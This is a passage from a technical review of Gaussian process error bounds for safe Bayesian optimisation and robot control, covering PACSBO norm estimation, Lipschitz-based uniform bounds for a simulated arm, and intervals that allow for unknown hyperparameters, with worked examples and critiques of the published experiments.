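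*PACSBO* instead assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues point out that this can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few measurements and the range of the coefficients is too small. The algorithm stayed safe when they tried a range of only 0.04 with a true norm of 2, but they note that with such a small range the neural network may have to provide the estimate on its own, and the guarantee then means little.

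For the 2025 version, Tokmak and colleagues generated 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, and the estimate was too low for 2 of them, well within the permitted 10 per cent. This result supports the calculation but provides little evidence for the assumption, because the test functions were also sums of kernel functions with random centres, much like the random functions in the algorithm. Functions from an orthonormal basis would be a harder test, since they exposed failures in the 2021 test that sums of kernel functions had missed. The researchers mention such bases as another way to generate the algorithm's random functions.

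Underestimating the norm causes errors in two parts of their algorithm, which uses the norm in β and, in place of L, to extend the safe set. To avoid overestimates, they also estimate the norm separately in small cubes around each trial, where the function is often smoother than it is overall.

In a simulation with a true norm of 5, this algorithm found the optimum without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt made unsafe trials with an assumed norm of 1, and did not find the optimum in the available trials with an assumed norm of 25. Tokmak and colleagues also tuned two gains of a controller that balances a real Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a motor-driven rotating arm. Over 30 trials, the algorithm improved the controller significantly and never broke the safety limit. The pendulum's true norm is unknown, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the trials were safe because the estimated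 norm was high enough or for some other reason.

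## Lipschitz bounds for a robot arm

The rigorous versions of SafeOpt depend on an RKHS norm that nobody can measure. In 2019, Lederer and colleagues proposed avoiding the norm by assuming that the unknown function f is a sample from the GP prior and that the noise is Gaussian. These assumptions make the GP's probabilities correct at each individual input, but the probabilities must still be extended to a whole region at once.

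### From a grid to every input

The proof uses a grid over the region, fine enough that every input lies within a distance τ of a grid point. The region's covering number M is the smallest number of points needed for this.

1. **One grid point.** Given the data, f(x) is Gaussian with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability that the error exceeds βσ(x) is at most exp(−β²/2).
2. **All grid points.** The probability that the error is too large at one or more of them is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, M exp(−β²/2), however strongly the errors are correlated. Setting this sum equal to δ gives β = √(2 log(M/δ)).
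3. **The gaps.** Between an input and its nearest grid point, f changes by at most L_f τ and the posterior mean by at most L_μ τ, where L_f and L_μ are Lipschitz constants. The standard deviation changes by at most some amount ω(τ).

Adding up these changes gives a uniform error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every x in the region satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) + γ(τ), with γ(τ) = (L_f + L_μ)τ + βω(τ)

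The grid exists only in the proof, so nobody has to evaluate the GP on it. The exact covering number M is hard to find, but an upper bound is enough. For a d-dimensional cube, M is at most (1 + side/τ)^d.

For a square of side 4 and δ = 0.01, a grid with τ = 0.01 has about 161,000 points and β is 5.8. With τ = 0.0001, the grid has 1.6 billion points and β is 7.2. Ten thousand times as many points make β only a quarter larger, because the number of points, M, appears in the formula for β inside a logarithm under a square root.

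Using more inputs is also practical, because β grows only with the square root of d even though the grid grows exponentially with d. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) relies on the same property, using a covering whose log size grows in proportion to the number of state and action dimensions.

### What the gaps cost

The term γ(τ) shrinks with τ but can grow with the number of measurements N. Lederer and colleagues give these limits, where L_k is the Lipschitz constant of the kernel:

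L_μ ≤ L_k √N ‖(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y‖

ω(τ) ≤ √(2τL_k(1 + N ‖(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹‖ max k))

In the worst case, the first bound grows in proportion to N and the second in proportion to √N. The real posterior mean does not keep getting steeper as data are added, so both bounds are very loose for large data sets.

*Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2023) removed N from the second limit. Two inputs with nearly the same prior behaviour have nearly the same posterior standard deviation, whatever the data, so ω(τ) ≤ √(2L_kτ). For stationary kernels, which depend only on the difference between two inputs, ω(τ) is proportional to τ, and for the squared-exponential kernel it is sτ/ℓ.

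The table shows βω(τ) for the square above, with unit kernel parameters, 81 measurements and a noise variance of 0.01. The 2019 column uses 100, the largest possible norm of the inverse matrix.

| τ | β | βω(τ), 2019 | βω(τ), 2023 | βω(τ), 2023, squared-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 57 | 0.63 | 0.058 |
| 0.0001 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.079 | 0.0007 |
| 0.00000001 | 9.4 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |

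A half-width of 57 is useless for a function whose typical size is 1, which is why the 2019 simulations used τ = 10⁻⁸. With the later limits, a much coarser grid is enough.

The interval can shrink to zero as data accumulate if τ falls fast enough (for example, as 1/N²) and σ falls faster than 1/√(log N) throughout the region. Lederer and colleagues calculate that, for the squared-exponential kernel, Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound requires σ to fall like (log N)^(−(d+1)/2), which is a stricter condition when there are several inputs.

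### A slope limit from the prior

The engineer still needs L_f. A simple physical model can sometimes supply it, and otherwise the prior can. The derivative of a GP is another GP, whose kernel comes from differentiating k once in each argument. The steepest slope of f is therefore the largest absolute value of a sample from this second GP. For one input, Lederer and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ_L it is no more than

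L_f = √(2 log(2/δ_L)) D + 12√6 max{D, √(rL′)}

D is the standard deviation of the slope, r is the length of the interval and L′ is the Lipschitz constant of the slope's kernel. The second term bounds the expected maximum, and the first allows for a sample that exceeds it. When L_f comes from this formula, δ_L must be added to δ.

For a squared-exponential kernel with unit parameters, D is 1. With δ_L = 0.01, the first term is 3.3 and the second is at least 29.4, so L_f is at least 32. On an interval of length 4, L_f is 72. Counting how often the slope crosses a given level shows that it exceeds about 3.3 with a probability of only 1 per cent, so this bound is more than 20 times too large. The factor 12√6 comes from a general inequality for the maximum of a GP, with constants that have to work for every kernel. In their own simulation, Lederer and colleagues found L_f to be 10 to 100 times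 too large.

This overestimate does little harm because L_f is multiplied only by τ. At τ = 0.0001, an L_f of 72 adds 0.007 to the half-width. On the square, making τ 20 times smaller would offset a 20-fold overestimate of L_f and raise β from 7.2 to 8.0. But LoSBO multiplies its Lipschitz constant by the whole distance between two trials, so the same overestimate would almost stop its search.

Some earlier work instead estimated L_f as the steepest slope of the posterior mean. Lederer and colleagues point out that this estimate is too low, because the mean is smoother than the functions it averages.

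The looseness does matter in the formula's second use, which is to check hyperparameters. In *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021) reject hyperparameters under which the GP could hardly produce slopes as steep as the engineer expects. Their revised formula gives about 34 instead of 72 in the example, but a GP whose slopes are ten times too small could still pass. They describe the check as a necessary condition, and in their simulations it greatly reduced violations of the bound without ruling them out.

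### The simulated arm

Lederer and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated arm that moves in a plane and has two joints, with links of unit length and unit mass. Its state consists of two joint angles and two joint velocities. For each joint, the theory assumes that

acceleration = f(x) + u

where u is the control input and f is unknown. The controller knows this structure, including the exact effect of u. In a real arm, the effect of a motor's torque on acceleration depends on the arm's posture, so an engineer would need a good model of the arm's inertia before using the theorem.

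Lederer and colleagues used 81 noisy measurements of the unknown accelerations as training data, at states where all four coordinates lay between −1 and 1. They measured the angles and velocities without noise. They concede that this is debatable, but argue that acceleration usually comes from differencing velocities and is much noisier. The bound had to hold for all four coordinates between −π and π, about 100 times the volume of the region with data. They treated L_f as known, divided δ between the two joints, and kept τ = 10⁻⁸ and δ = 0.01 from an earlier example.

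These settings give β of about 13. For a seven-joint arm, with 14 state coordinates, β would be about 24.

Each joint had to follow a sinusoidal trajectory. Let e₁ be its position error, e₂ its velocity error and r = ae₁ + e₂ a combination of the two. The controller is

u = −μ(x) + desired acceleration − cr − ae₂

with gains a = 1 and c = 7. The term −μ(x) cancels the GP's estimate of f, a technique called feedback linearisation, and the last two terms correct the remaining errors. Substituting u into the arm's equation leaves

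ṙ = f(x) − μ(x) − cr

where the dot means the rate of change. If the GP were exact, r would decay to zero.

When the GP is not exact, r can still be bounded with a Lyapunov argument. The argument uses V = r²/2, which is zero when r is zero and positive otherwise. If η is the uniform error bound, the rate of change of V is at most |r|(η − c|r|), so V falls whenever |r| exceeds η/c. Therefore r ends up between −η/c and η/c.

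From this, Lederer and colleagues conclude that the tracking error converges to the region where

√(e₁² + e₂²) ≤ η(x) / (c√(a² + 1))

They drew the corresponding region around the arm and concluded that the arm would stay inside it after an initial phase. In the simulation, the angles and velocities converged to the desired trajectories. They reported no figures for the size of the region or the remaining error.

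### Why the stated region is too small

The limit on r does not imply the limit on the total error, because position and velocity errors of opposite sign can cancel in r. As a counterexample, a constant model error of size η makes the joint settle with no velocity error and a position error of η/(ac). With a = 1, this position error is 41 per cent beyond the edge of the stated region.

The argument does support a larger region. Since e₂ is the rate of change of e₁, the definition of r gives ė₁ = −ae₁ + r. If η is the largest value of the bound in the region the arm visits, the position error is therefore eventually at most η/(ac) and the velocity error at most 2η/c. With β = 13 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.1, η is about 1.3, so the position error of each joint is eventually at most 0.19 radians, or 11 degrees. If the standard deviation is 1, the limit is 1.9 radians, which is of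 little use for keeping an arm away from a person.

In 2021, Lederer and colleagues used a different Lyapunov function, V = eᵀPe, where e contains both errors. They chose the matrix P so that V falls at the rate ‖e‖² when the model is exact. The resulting set is bounded in every direction. The new theorem also restricts the starting states so that the arm cannot leave the region where the error bound holds, which the 2019 theorem did not do.

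They repeated the arm simulation with 81 evenly spaced points between −1.5 and 1.5 and higher gains of 15 and 3. At these gains and a constant η, the new set includes position errors up to about 0.05η, a little over twice the 0.022η that a constant model error would cause. The paper's introduction mentions an experiment with a robotic manipulator, but they simulated this arm too.

A simpler 2019 simulation shows more clearly how the guarantee depends on data. A system with two state variables had to follow a circle, and the 81 training points covered only one side of it. Both the guaranteed region and the actual tracking error grew on the side without data. Lederer and colleagues describe the bound there as rather conservative.

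### How much data a given accuracy needs

The posterior variance at an input depends mostly on the measurements nearby. Suppose n measurements lie within a distance ρ of x, and the kernel decreases with distance. Lederer and colleagues show that

σ²(x) ≤ k(0) − k(ρ)² / (k(0) + σₙ²/n)

With unit parameters and a noise variance of 0.01, one measurement within 0.1 of x guarantees a standard deviation of at most 0.14. A hundred measurements within the same distance lower this bound only to 0.10, because the formula treats them all as if they were exactly 0.1 away. If all hundred lie within 0.01, the bound is 0.014.

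Dense measurements along a line through x are enough, so the data need not surround x on all sides. This suits a machine that collects data by moving along a trajectory.

In 2023, Lederer and colleagues combined the number of nearby points and their distance into a single measure of data density. The guaranteed standard deviation falls with the square root of this density. If the feedback gains rise slowly to match the growth of β, the guaranteed tracking error falls at the same rate, so halving the error requires four times the density along the reference trajectory.

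Achieving that density everywhere takes many measurements. For N measurements spread evenly over d inputs, the paper gives a standard deviation that falls like N^(−1/(2d+2)), so halving it for the arm's four inputs would take 1,024 times as many. This rate appears too pessimistic, because the radius of the neighbourhood defined in the same paper leads to N^(−1/(d+2)), which would require 64 times as many. In the 2021 simulations, the guaranteed error also fell faster than the theory predicted.

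A tracking error also makes the model worse, by carrying the system away from the reference trajectory and the data collected there. The 2023 theorem includes this effect. Its limit on the tracking error is

ζη / (κ − ζβL_σ)

where η is now the largest error bound along the reference trajectory, κ is the rate at which the feedback removes errors, ζ measures how strongly model errors affect the state, and L_σ limits how fast σ can change. If κ is smaller than ζβL_σ, the theorem guarantees nothing. A large β therefore widens the error bound and also demands stronger feedback.

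Strong feedback alone could achieve any accuracy in theory, but the required gain κ grows in proportion to 1/ē, where ē is the permitted error. With enough data, κ grows only like √(log(1/ē)). The slower growth matters on real machines because high gains amplify sensor noise and demand more than the motors can deliver.

Lederer and colleagues turned the result into a procedure that follows the trajectory, refits the GP to the new data and repeats. In their simulation, each repetition was guaranteed to shrink the tracking error bound by at least 5 per cent, and the first ten shrank it faster. At the guaranteed rate, a tenfold reduction takes 45 repetitions. Each has a failure probability of δ = 0.01, so the guarantee for the whole run holds with a probability of only 55 per cent. Dividing δ by 45 would raise that probability to 99 per cent and add only about 7.6 to β².

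### One arm or an average over arms

The theorem's 1 per cent is a share of the functions the prior might produce, whereas Fiedler and colleagues want a guarantee for one fixed system. If an arm's dynamics are in that 1 per cent, the bound may fail every time an engineer collects fresh data on the arm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) also considers a fixed unknown function more appropriate for many uses of learning in control. Scampicchio and colleagues recommend non-Bayesian bounds when an application needs robust guarantees.

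Lederer and colleagues reply that the norm-based alternative restricts f too much. The GP's sample space contains the RKHS and is, in their words, "far 'larger'". They add that changing the hyperparameters can invalidate a norm bound B, but only changes the probabilities of functions in the sample space.

The size of the sample space is weak support for a safety guarantee, because the theorem covers only a subset of the functions in that space. This subset has 99 per cent of the probability, and the hyperparameters determine which functions belong to it.

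In the one-observation example, on an interval of length 4 with τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, β is 4.6. With length-scale 3 and a measurement of 1 at x = 0, the lower bound at x = 1 is about −0.8, including γ(τ). The bound therefore covers a function with f(1) = −0.5, which the usual two standard deviations would miss. A function with f(1) = −1 falls outside the bound in nearly every repetition of the experiment, even though the prior does not rule it out.

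Lederer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They write that the bound can describe a set that has high prior probability but excludes the true function, if that function has a low prior density. They consider the problem manageable in practice because engineers can tune the kernel or recalibrate the GP after training.

Their case against the norm itself is stronger. In 2019 they gave three reasons earlier bounds did not suit the arm: the bounds excluded Gaussian noise, used constants that were hard to compute, and required a norm that was hard to verify. The 2021 theorem by Fiedler and colleagues removed the first two problems. In 2025, Fiedler and colleagues wrote that assuming f belongs to the RKHS is harmless in most cases, but that assuming a known limit on its norm is a severe limitation. Tokmak and colleagues argue that a tight norm bound is itself a form of prior knowledge. So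 both approaches need information about f that the data do not provide.

The arm simulation cannot settle the dispute, because it tested one function and the 99 per cent probability applies across many, but it does show where an engineer might doubt the prior. An arm's dynamics include centrifugal forces, which grow with the square of velocity, so they are about ten times as large at a velocity of π as at 1. A squared-exponential prior assumes that f varies equally at all velocities. The training data stopped at a velocity of 1 but the bound extended to π, so outside the data the guarantee relied on a prior that does not match how arms behave. A β of 13 may have made the bound wide enough to cover the mismatch, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

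## Intervals that allow for unknown hyperparameters

The bound for the robot arm assumes the prior has the right length-scale, signal variance and noise variance. Engineers usually fit all three by maximising the marginal likelihood. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes this procedure as typical and keeps the fitted values fixed when computing its error bounds. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2022) instead widens the interval to cover all hyperparameters in a range inferred from the data.

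### How a good fit can be overconfident

In the earlier example with measurements of 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, the marginal likelihood is higher at ℓ = 3 than at ℓ = 1, and it keeps rising with the length-scale without reaching a maximum. In the limit, f is constant under the GP, which predicts 0.995 with a standard deviation of 0.07 at every input. With ℓ = 1, the standard deviation at x = 3 is 0.99, about 14 times as large. Yet the likelihood in the limit is only 6.4 times the likelihood at ℓ = 1, which is weak evidence for such a narrow interval.

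*Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (Karvonen and Oates, 2022) proves a general version of this for Matérn-type kernels and noiseless data. If there are at least two measurements and they all differ from the prior mean by the same amount, the maximum-likelihood length-scale is infinite and the posterior variance is zero everywhere. Such data could arise when a GP models a residual and the nominal model is wrong by a constant offset.

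Karvonen and Oates also show that several obvious remedies fail. Leave-one-out cross-validation gives an infinite length-scale on the same data, and so does fitting the signal variance or the prior mean along with the length-scale. A noise term stops tiny changes in the data from causing abrupt changes in the predictions, but in their numerical tests the length-scale was still infinite when the assumed noise was large enough. A hyperprior (a prior distribution over the hyperparameters) can keep the estimate finite, but they call this rather arbitrary because the hyperprior then determines the estimate.

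Capone and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the likelihood. If it has a sharp peak, the true hyperparameters are probably close to the fitted ones. With little data, the likelihood often falls off slowly, so much shorter length-scales remain plausible, but the standard method uses only the peak. The interval then widens too slowly away from the data. A fitted signal variance that is too low also caps the interval's width at too small a value.

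The length-scale affects which actions an algorithm classifies as safe. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes the tilt and beamwidth of an antenna, reports extra experiments in which a different length-scale widened the safe region. This increased exploration but also the risk of unsafe choices.

### Averaging over length-scales or covering them all

A fully Bayesian GP also starts from a hyperprior. Bayes' rule combines it with the marginal likelihood into a posterior over hyperparameters, and the GP averages its predictions over that posterior. Suppose the only candidates in the one-observation example are ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 3, with equal prior probability. A single measurement does not distinguish them, so each keeps a probability of one half. The averaged prediction at x = 1 has a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with standard deviations of 0.80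 for ℓ = 1 and 0.34 for ℓ = 3. The averaged interval is therefore still too narrow if the true length-scale is 1.

Capone and colleagues use the same posterior but plan for the worst case. They set a lower and an upper limit for each hyperparameter, choosing the smallest such box that contains a share 1 − δ of the posterior. They then build the interval from the shortest length-scales in the box. In the example, a box from 1 to 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.80.

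The engineer can find the box by numerical integration, by random sampling, or by approximating the posterior as Gaussian. After that, each prediction takes only twice as much computation as with a standard GP, whereas a fully Bayesian GP may require evaluating many GPs for each prediction.

### The lemma and the two theorems

The theory applies to stationary kernels whose Fourier transform never increases with frequency, such as the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels. It assumes that the unknown function f is a sample from a GP whose length-scales are drawn from the hyperprior. It also requires a scaling factor β(ℓ) that, for any fixed length-scales ℓ, gives a uniform error bound with probability at least 1 − ρ. The bound by Lederer and colleagues can supply this factor.

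Let ℓ′ be the list of shortest length-scales in the box and ℓ″ the list of longest ones. The lemma limits the posterior standard deviation for any ℓ between them:

σ_ℓ(x) ≤ γ σ_ℓ′(x) for every x, where γ² = (ℓ″₁/ℓ′₁) × … × (ℓ″_d/ℓ′_d)

The proof subtracts the kernel for ℓ from γ² times the kernel for ℓ′. The Fourier transform of the difference is never negative, so the difference is a valid kernel. A GP with the scaled kernel is therefore the original GP plus an independent random function, which cannot reduce the posterior variance.

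In the first theorem, the engineer knows that the true length-scales lie in the box. The posterior mean μ₀ may use any length-scales in the box, such as the maximum-likelihood ones. With probability at least 1 − ρ, every x then satisfies

|f(x) − μ₀(x)| ≤ β̄ σ_ℓ′(x), where β̄ = γ (max β(ℓ) + 2‖y‖/σₙ)

The maximum is over all ℓ in the box, and ‖y‖ is the length of the vector of measurements. The term 2‖y‖/σₙ allows for the difference between μ₀ and the posterior mean with the true length-scales.

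In the second theorem, the box comes from the data. It contains the true length-scales with probability at least 1 − δ, so the same bound holds with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

Capone and colleagues suspected that γ is too cautious for the squared-exponential kernel, because the lemma held with γ = 1 in all their experiments. For this kernel, the lemma always holds with γ = 1, because a squared-exponential kernel with a shorter length-scale equals the one with the longer length-scale multiplied by a third squared-exponential kernel. Oppenheim's inequality, a classical result about products of matrices, implies that this multiplication never lowers the posterior variance. The term for the difference between the means still needs γ.

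### A wider hyperprior can give a narrower interval

With this method, the engineer doesn't have to guess the limits of the box, but those limits depend on the hyperprior. The effect is large with the two measurements of 1 because the likelihood is nearly flat. For each of three hyperpriors, the table gives the narrowest box that holds 95 per cent of the posterior and the resulting standard deviation at x = 3.

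| Hyperprior for the length-scale | Shortest length-scale in the box | Standard deviation at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.1 to 10 | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| Uniform from 0.1 to 100 | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| Uniform in the logarithm, from 0.1 to 100 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

Raising the upper limit from 10 to 100 can be the less cautious choice, even though it admits more possibilities. A uniform hyperprior from 0.1 to 100 puts 90 per cent of its probability above 10, so the box can leave out all the short length-scales and still hold 95 per cent.

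Capone and colleagues used uniform hyperpriors in most of their experiments, over ranges they describe as very large, such as 0.1 to 100 for the Boston housing data. With enough data the likelihood outweighs the hyperprior, but the method is meant for cases with too little data to determine the length-scale.

### A factor of 200 in the theorem and 1.41 in the tests

For 100 measurements of size 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, ‖y‖ is 10 and the term 2‖y‖/σₙ is 200. The theorem multiplies this term by γ, which is again about 1,450 for 21 inputs if each length-scale is known to within a factor of 2.

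Almost all of this is slack. In the one-observation example with a box from 1 to 3, the theorem allows the two posterior means at x = 1 to differ by 28, but they differ by only 0.34. The printed proof also mistakenly omits a cross term when it squares the difference between two functions. The theorem still holds because the proof overestimates the norm of each posterior mean by a factor of 2. Correcting both would reduce the 200 to 141.

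Capone and colleagues point out that an engineer can replace 2‖y‖/σₙ with a smaller number after comparing the posterior means for different length-scales. In the example, adding 0.34 to the half-width is enough at x = 1. The interval is centred on the mean for ℓ = 3, and its half-width is two standard deviations for ℓ = 1 plus 0.34. It runs from −1.00 to 2.87 and contains f(1) = −0.5, which the standard interval for ℓ = 3 excludes.

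In their experiments they left out the term and set γ to 1. They set the scaling factor to 2, which they describe as a common choice in safety-critical applications. But their formula takes the square root of this factor, so the half-width was √2, or about 1.41, standard deviations, whereas the quadrotor experiments with SafeOpt used two. Even with the right hyperparameters, a Gaussian variable falls more than 1.41 standard deviations from its mean about 16 per cent of the time. This is the failure rate at one input, and a uniform error bound would fail more often. The experiments therefore test the idea of using the shortest plausible length-scales, not the theorem's interval.

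### Violation rates on robot-arm and housing data

Capone and colleagues compared their interval with those of a standard GP and a fully Bayesian GP on four public data sets. They drew the training and test points at random, 10 times for the Sarcos data and 100 times for the others. The Sarcos data are the joint torques of the hydraulic robot arm from the first section. The table gives the fraction of test outputs outside each interval.

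| Data set | Inputs | Training points | New interval | Standard GP | Fully Bayesian GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcos robot arm | 21 | 850 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Sarcos robot arm | 21 | 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.97 | – |
| Sarcos robot arm | 21 | 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.97 | – |
| Boston housing | 13 | 50 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Boston housing | 13 | 450 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
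| Wine quality | 11 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Mauna Loa CO₂ | 1 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Mauna Loa CO₂ | 1 | 300 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The new interval never did worse than the standard one, but it could hardly have done so. Both have the same centre and scaling factor, and shorter length-scales give the new interval a larger standard deviation. Capone and colleagues stress that it will be more conservative. They don't report how much wider it was, which matters because an interval as wide as the whole range of torques would also score 0.00.

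The result of the comparison with the fully Bayesian GP is less fixed in advance, because that GP also has a different mean. On the Sarcos data with 850 points, averaging over the hyperparameters still left 76 per cent of the outputs outside the interval. The fully Bayesian GP was impractical for the two larger Sarcos sets because it needed too many samples.

The new method also changed between the Sarcos rows. For 5,000 and 10,000 points, Capone and colleagues replaced the uniform hyperprior with a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood values, and approximated the posterior as Gaussian. Otherwise, the box could have been extremely conservative. Its size now depended on how narrow they made the hyperprior, so the fall from 0.08 to 0.00 does not show the effect of more data alone.

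On the Boston data, the violation rate of the new interval rose from 0.19 to 0.35 as the training set grew. More data usually shrink the box toward the maximum-likelihood values, so the new interval approaches the standard one. The box only allows for uncertainty about the hyperparameters, so it gives no protection if house prices don't follow a squared-exponential GP with Gaussian noise for any length-scale.

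### Noisy outputs and a noise-free interval

The rise on the Boston data may also have a simpler cause, the omission of measurement noise from the interval. The printed formula for the violation rate compares |y − μ₀(x)| with √2 σ_ℓ′(x), where y is a noisy test measurement but σ_ℓ′ is the standard deviation for f alone. Neither the paper nor its appendix mentions adding the noise variance. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023), a follow-up that sets the interval with held-out data, does include it in the variance formula.

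If Capone and colleagues used the formula as printed, even a perfect GP would have a high violation rate:

| Standard deviation for f | Outputs outside a correct interval for f |
|---|---|
| Equal to the noise | 32% |
| One third of the noise | 65% |
| One tenth of the noise | 89% |

The rate would also rise with more data, because σ shrinks while the noise stays the same. All three Boston rates did rise. The wine results, however, suggest that the calculation included the noise. A correct noise-free interval would miss more than 16 per cent of noisy outputs, but the standard GP missed only 4 per cent. A GP with far too large a signal variance could also produce this result.

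The miss rate of 0.98 on the Sarcos data is hard to explain by noise alone. To miss 98 per cent of outputs, a correct interval for f would need a standard deviation about 1/56 that of the noise. Even if f were a single unknown constant, 850 measurements would reduce it only to 1/29. If f were a linear function of 21 inputs, a correct interval would miss about 82 per cent of outputs. The standard GP was therefore probably overconfident, but the printed formula could account for much of the miss rate.

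The new and standard intervals rank the same under either reading, but the absolute rates are not reliable enough for an engineer to estimate how often f itself leaves the interval.

### A one-link arm with ten measurements

Capone and colleagues also simulated an arm with one link and a motor. The state consists of the arm's angle φ, its angular velocity and the motor torque τ, and the control input u is the motor voltage:

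Dφ̈ + Bφ̇ + G sin φ = τ

Mτ̇ + Hτ + Zφ̇ = u

The parameters are D = B = 1, G = Z = 10, M = 0.05 and H = 0.5. The controller has a separate GP for each of the three state equations, trained on ten measurements from a gentle sinusoidal motion. The researchers cite earlier work in which 50 points were enough for good control.

The controller uses backstepping. It treats the angular velocity as if it were an input that steers the angle, then treats the torque as an input that steers the velocity, and finally chooses the voltage that produces the desired torque. At each stage it cancels the GP's estimate of the unknown dynamics and corrects the remaining error with a feedback gain that depends on the state x:

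C(x) = (1/ε) √(β̄₁²σ₁²(x) + β̄₂²σ₂²(x) + β̄₃²σ₃²(x))

Here ε is the permitted tracking error, and each σ is computed with the shortest length-scales in its box. If the three error bounds hold, a Lyapunov argument like the one for the two-joint arm shows that the total error shrinks whenever it exceeds ε. The theorem gives a probability of at least (1 − ρ)³(1 − δ)³. With δ = 0.05, the factor (1 − δ)³ alone is 86 per cent. The factor (1 − ρ)³ has no rigorous value in the simulation, which again used 1.41 standard deviations.

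The task was to bring the arm to the origin with ε = 1, from 100 random starting states. The controller with the new interval reached the required accuracy, but those with standard and fully Bayesian GPs did not. Capone and colleagues plot the median error with the upper and lower deciles, so the plot does not rule out failures in a few of the 100 runs.

The result is weak evidence that the new interval has the right width. The gain is proportional to the standard deviation, so a wider interval produces stronger feedback and a smaller error. An interval ten times too wide would have done at least as well in a simulation without limits on the motor. The paper does not report the gains or the voltages.

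According to the appendix, the hyperprior allowed length-scales only up to 0.01. If this is not a misprint and the researchers did not rescale the inputs, the posterior standard deviation is close to its prior value almost everywhere, so the controller's gain would be nearly constant and the ten measurements would contribute little to its success.

### A retest that counts width

Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, retested the method with a score that penalises wide intervals. The score is the average width as a fraction of the range of the data. If coverage falls short of the target, they multiply the width by 1 + exp(50 × shortfall), so missing the target by ten percentage points multiplies the score by about 150. Lower scores are better. These are the scores at a target of 95 per cent:

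| Data set | 2022 method | Standard GP |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 7.02 | 69.02 |
| Boston housing | 1.28 | 4.94 |
| Sarcos robot arm | 0.51 | 3.44 |
| Earthquakes | 8.41 | 3.00 |
| Mauna Loa CO₂ | 239.41 | 3.30 |
| Car fuel use | 3.23 | 2.34 |

The 2022 method did better than the standard GP on three data sets and worse on the other three. On the Sarcos data, its intervals spanned 51 per cent of the range of torques when they reached the target, and at most about a quarter when they did not. On the Boston data, they either missed the target or were wider than the range of house prices.

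The Mauna Loa score implies a coverage of 84 per cent or less, unless the intervals were wider than the range of the data. The method had no violations on the same series in the 2022 test, where Capone and colleagues used a kernel with 20 periodic components, which suits a record with a yearly cycle. Liu and Kok used a squared-exponential kernel for every method. The kernel probably explains much of the difference, since a squared-exponential kernel is not periodic at any length-scale. Liu and Kok also had to borrow hyperparameter ranges from similar data sets when no ranges were available for the one they were testing.

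Liu and Kok's method had the lowest scores on five of the six data sets. On the sixth, the synthetic functions, it scored 1.50, just behind the 1.49 of the 2021 bound by Fiedler and colleagues. The method sorts the training inputs into groups, predicts the average output of the nearest group, and sets the interval from the largest distance within that group, measured through the kernel. The interval doesn't depend on the posterior variance, but Liu and Kok still fit the kernel by maximum likelihood. A length-scale that is too long makes all these distances too small, and an infinite one makes them zero.

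### Successors and frequentist counterparts

Other recent work protects against different errors. In *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, Li and Luo (2026) raise the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1, which for Gaussian noise is equivalent to dividing the noise variance by α. They prove bounds on the total loss of an optimiser that learns its hyperparameters while it runs, but these concern performance, not safety. Tempering also adds little uncertainty far from the data. In the one-observation example with ℓ = 3, setting α = 0.5 raises the standard deviation at x = 1 only from 0.34 to 0.35.

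Scampicchio and colleagues mention a version of the Lipschitz bound for Student-t processes, which generalise GPs. This version is looser but more robust to outliers. A Student-t process widens its interval when the measurements are larger than the prior expects, much as if the signal variance were unknown. The engineer still has to choose the length-scale.

The 2022 method seems to be mostly an optional extra. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) lists it among techniques that an engineer could easily add to deal with a wrong kernel. The control test in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) fixes both the length-scale and the norm bound in advance.

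Capone and colleagues see no direct counterpart to their method for a fixed function with a bounded RKHS norm, and consider this a strong argument for the Bayesian view. Part of the method still carries over. If an engineer knows a box containing the true length-scales and a bound B on the function's norm under them, the norm under the shortest length-scales in the box, ℓ′, is at most γB. The 2021 theorem by Fiedler and colleagues then applies with ℓ′ and γB. The posterior mean can also use ℓ′, which avoids both the term 2‖y‖/σₙ and their much looser bound for a mismatched kernel.

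A fixed function comes with no probability distribution over length-scales, so the box cannot be inferred from one. In 2019 Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause avoided the need for a box by gradually shortening the length-scale as an optimiser runs, until it is short enough. Their algorithm converges to the best setting, but Capone and colleagues consider it unsuitable for safety-critical uses, where the interval has to be wide enough from the first trial.

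## A control benchmark for assumptions about noise

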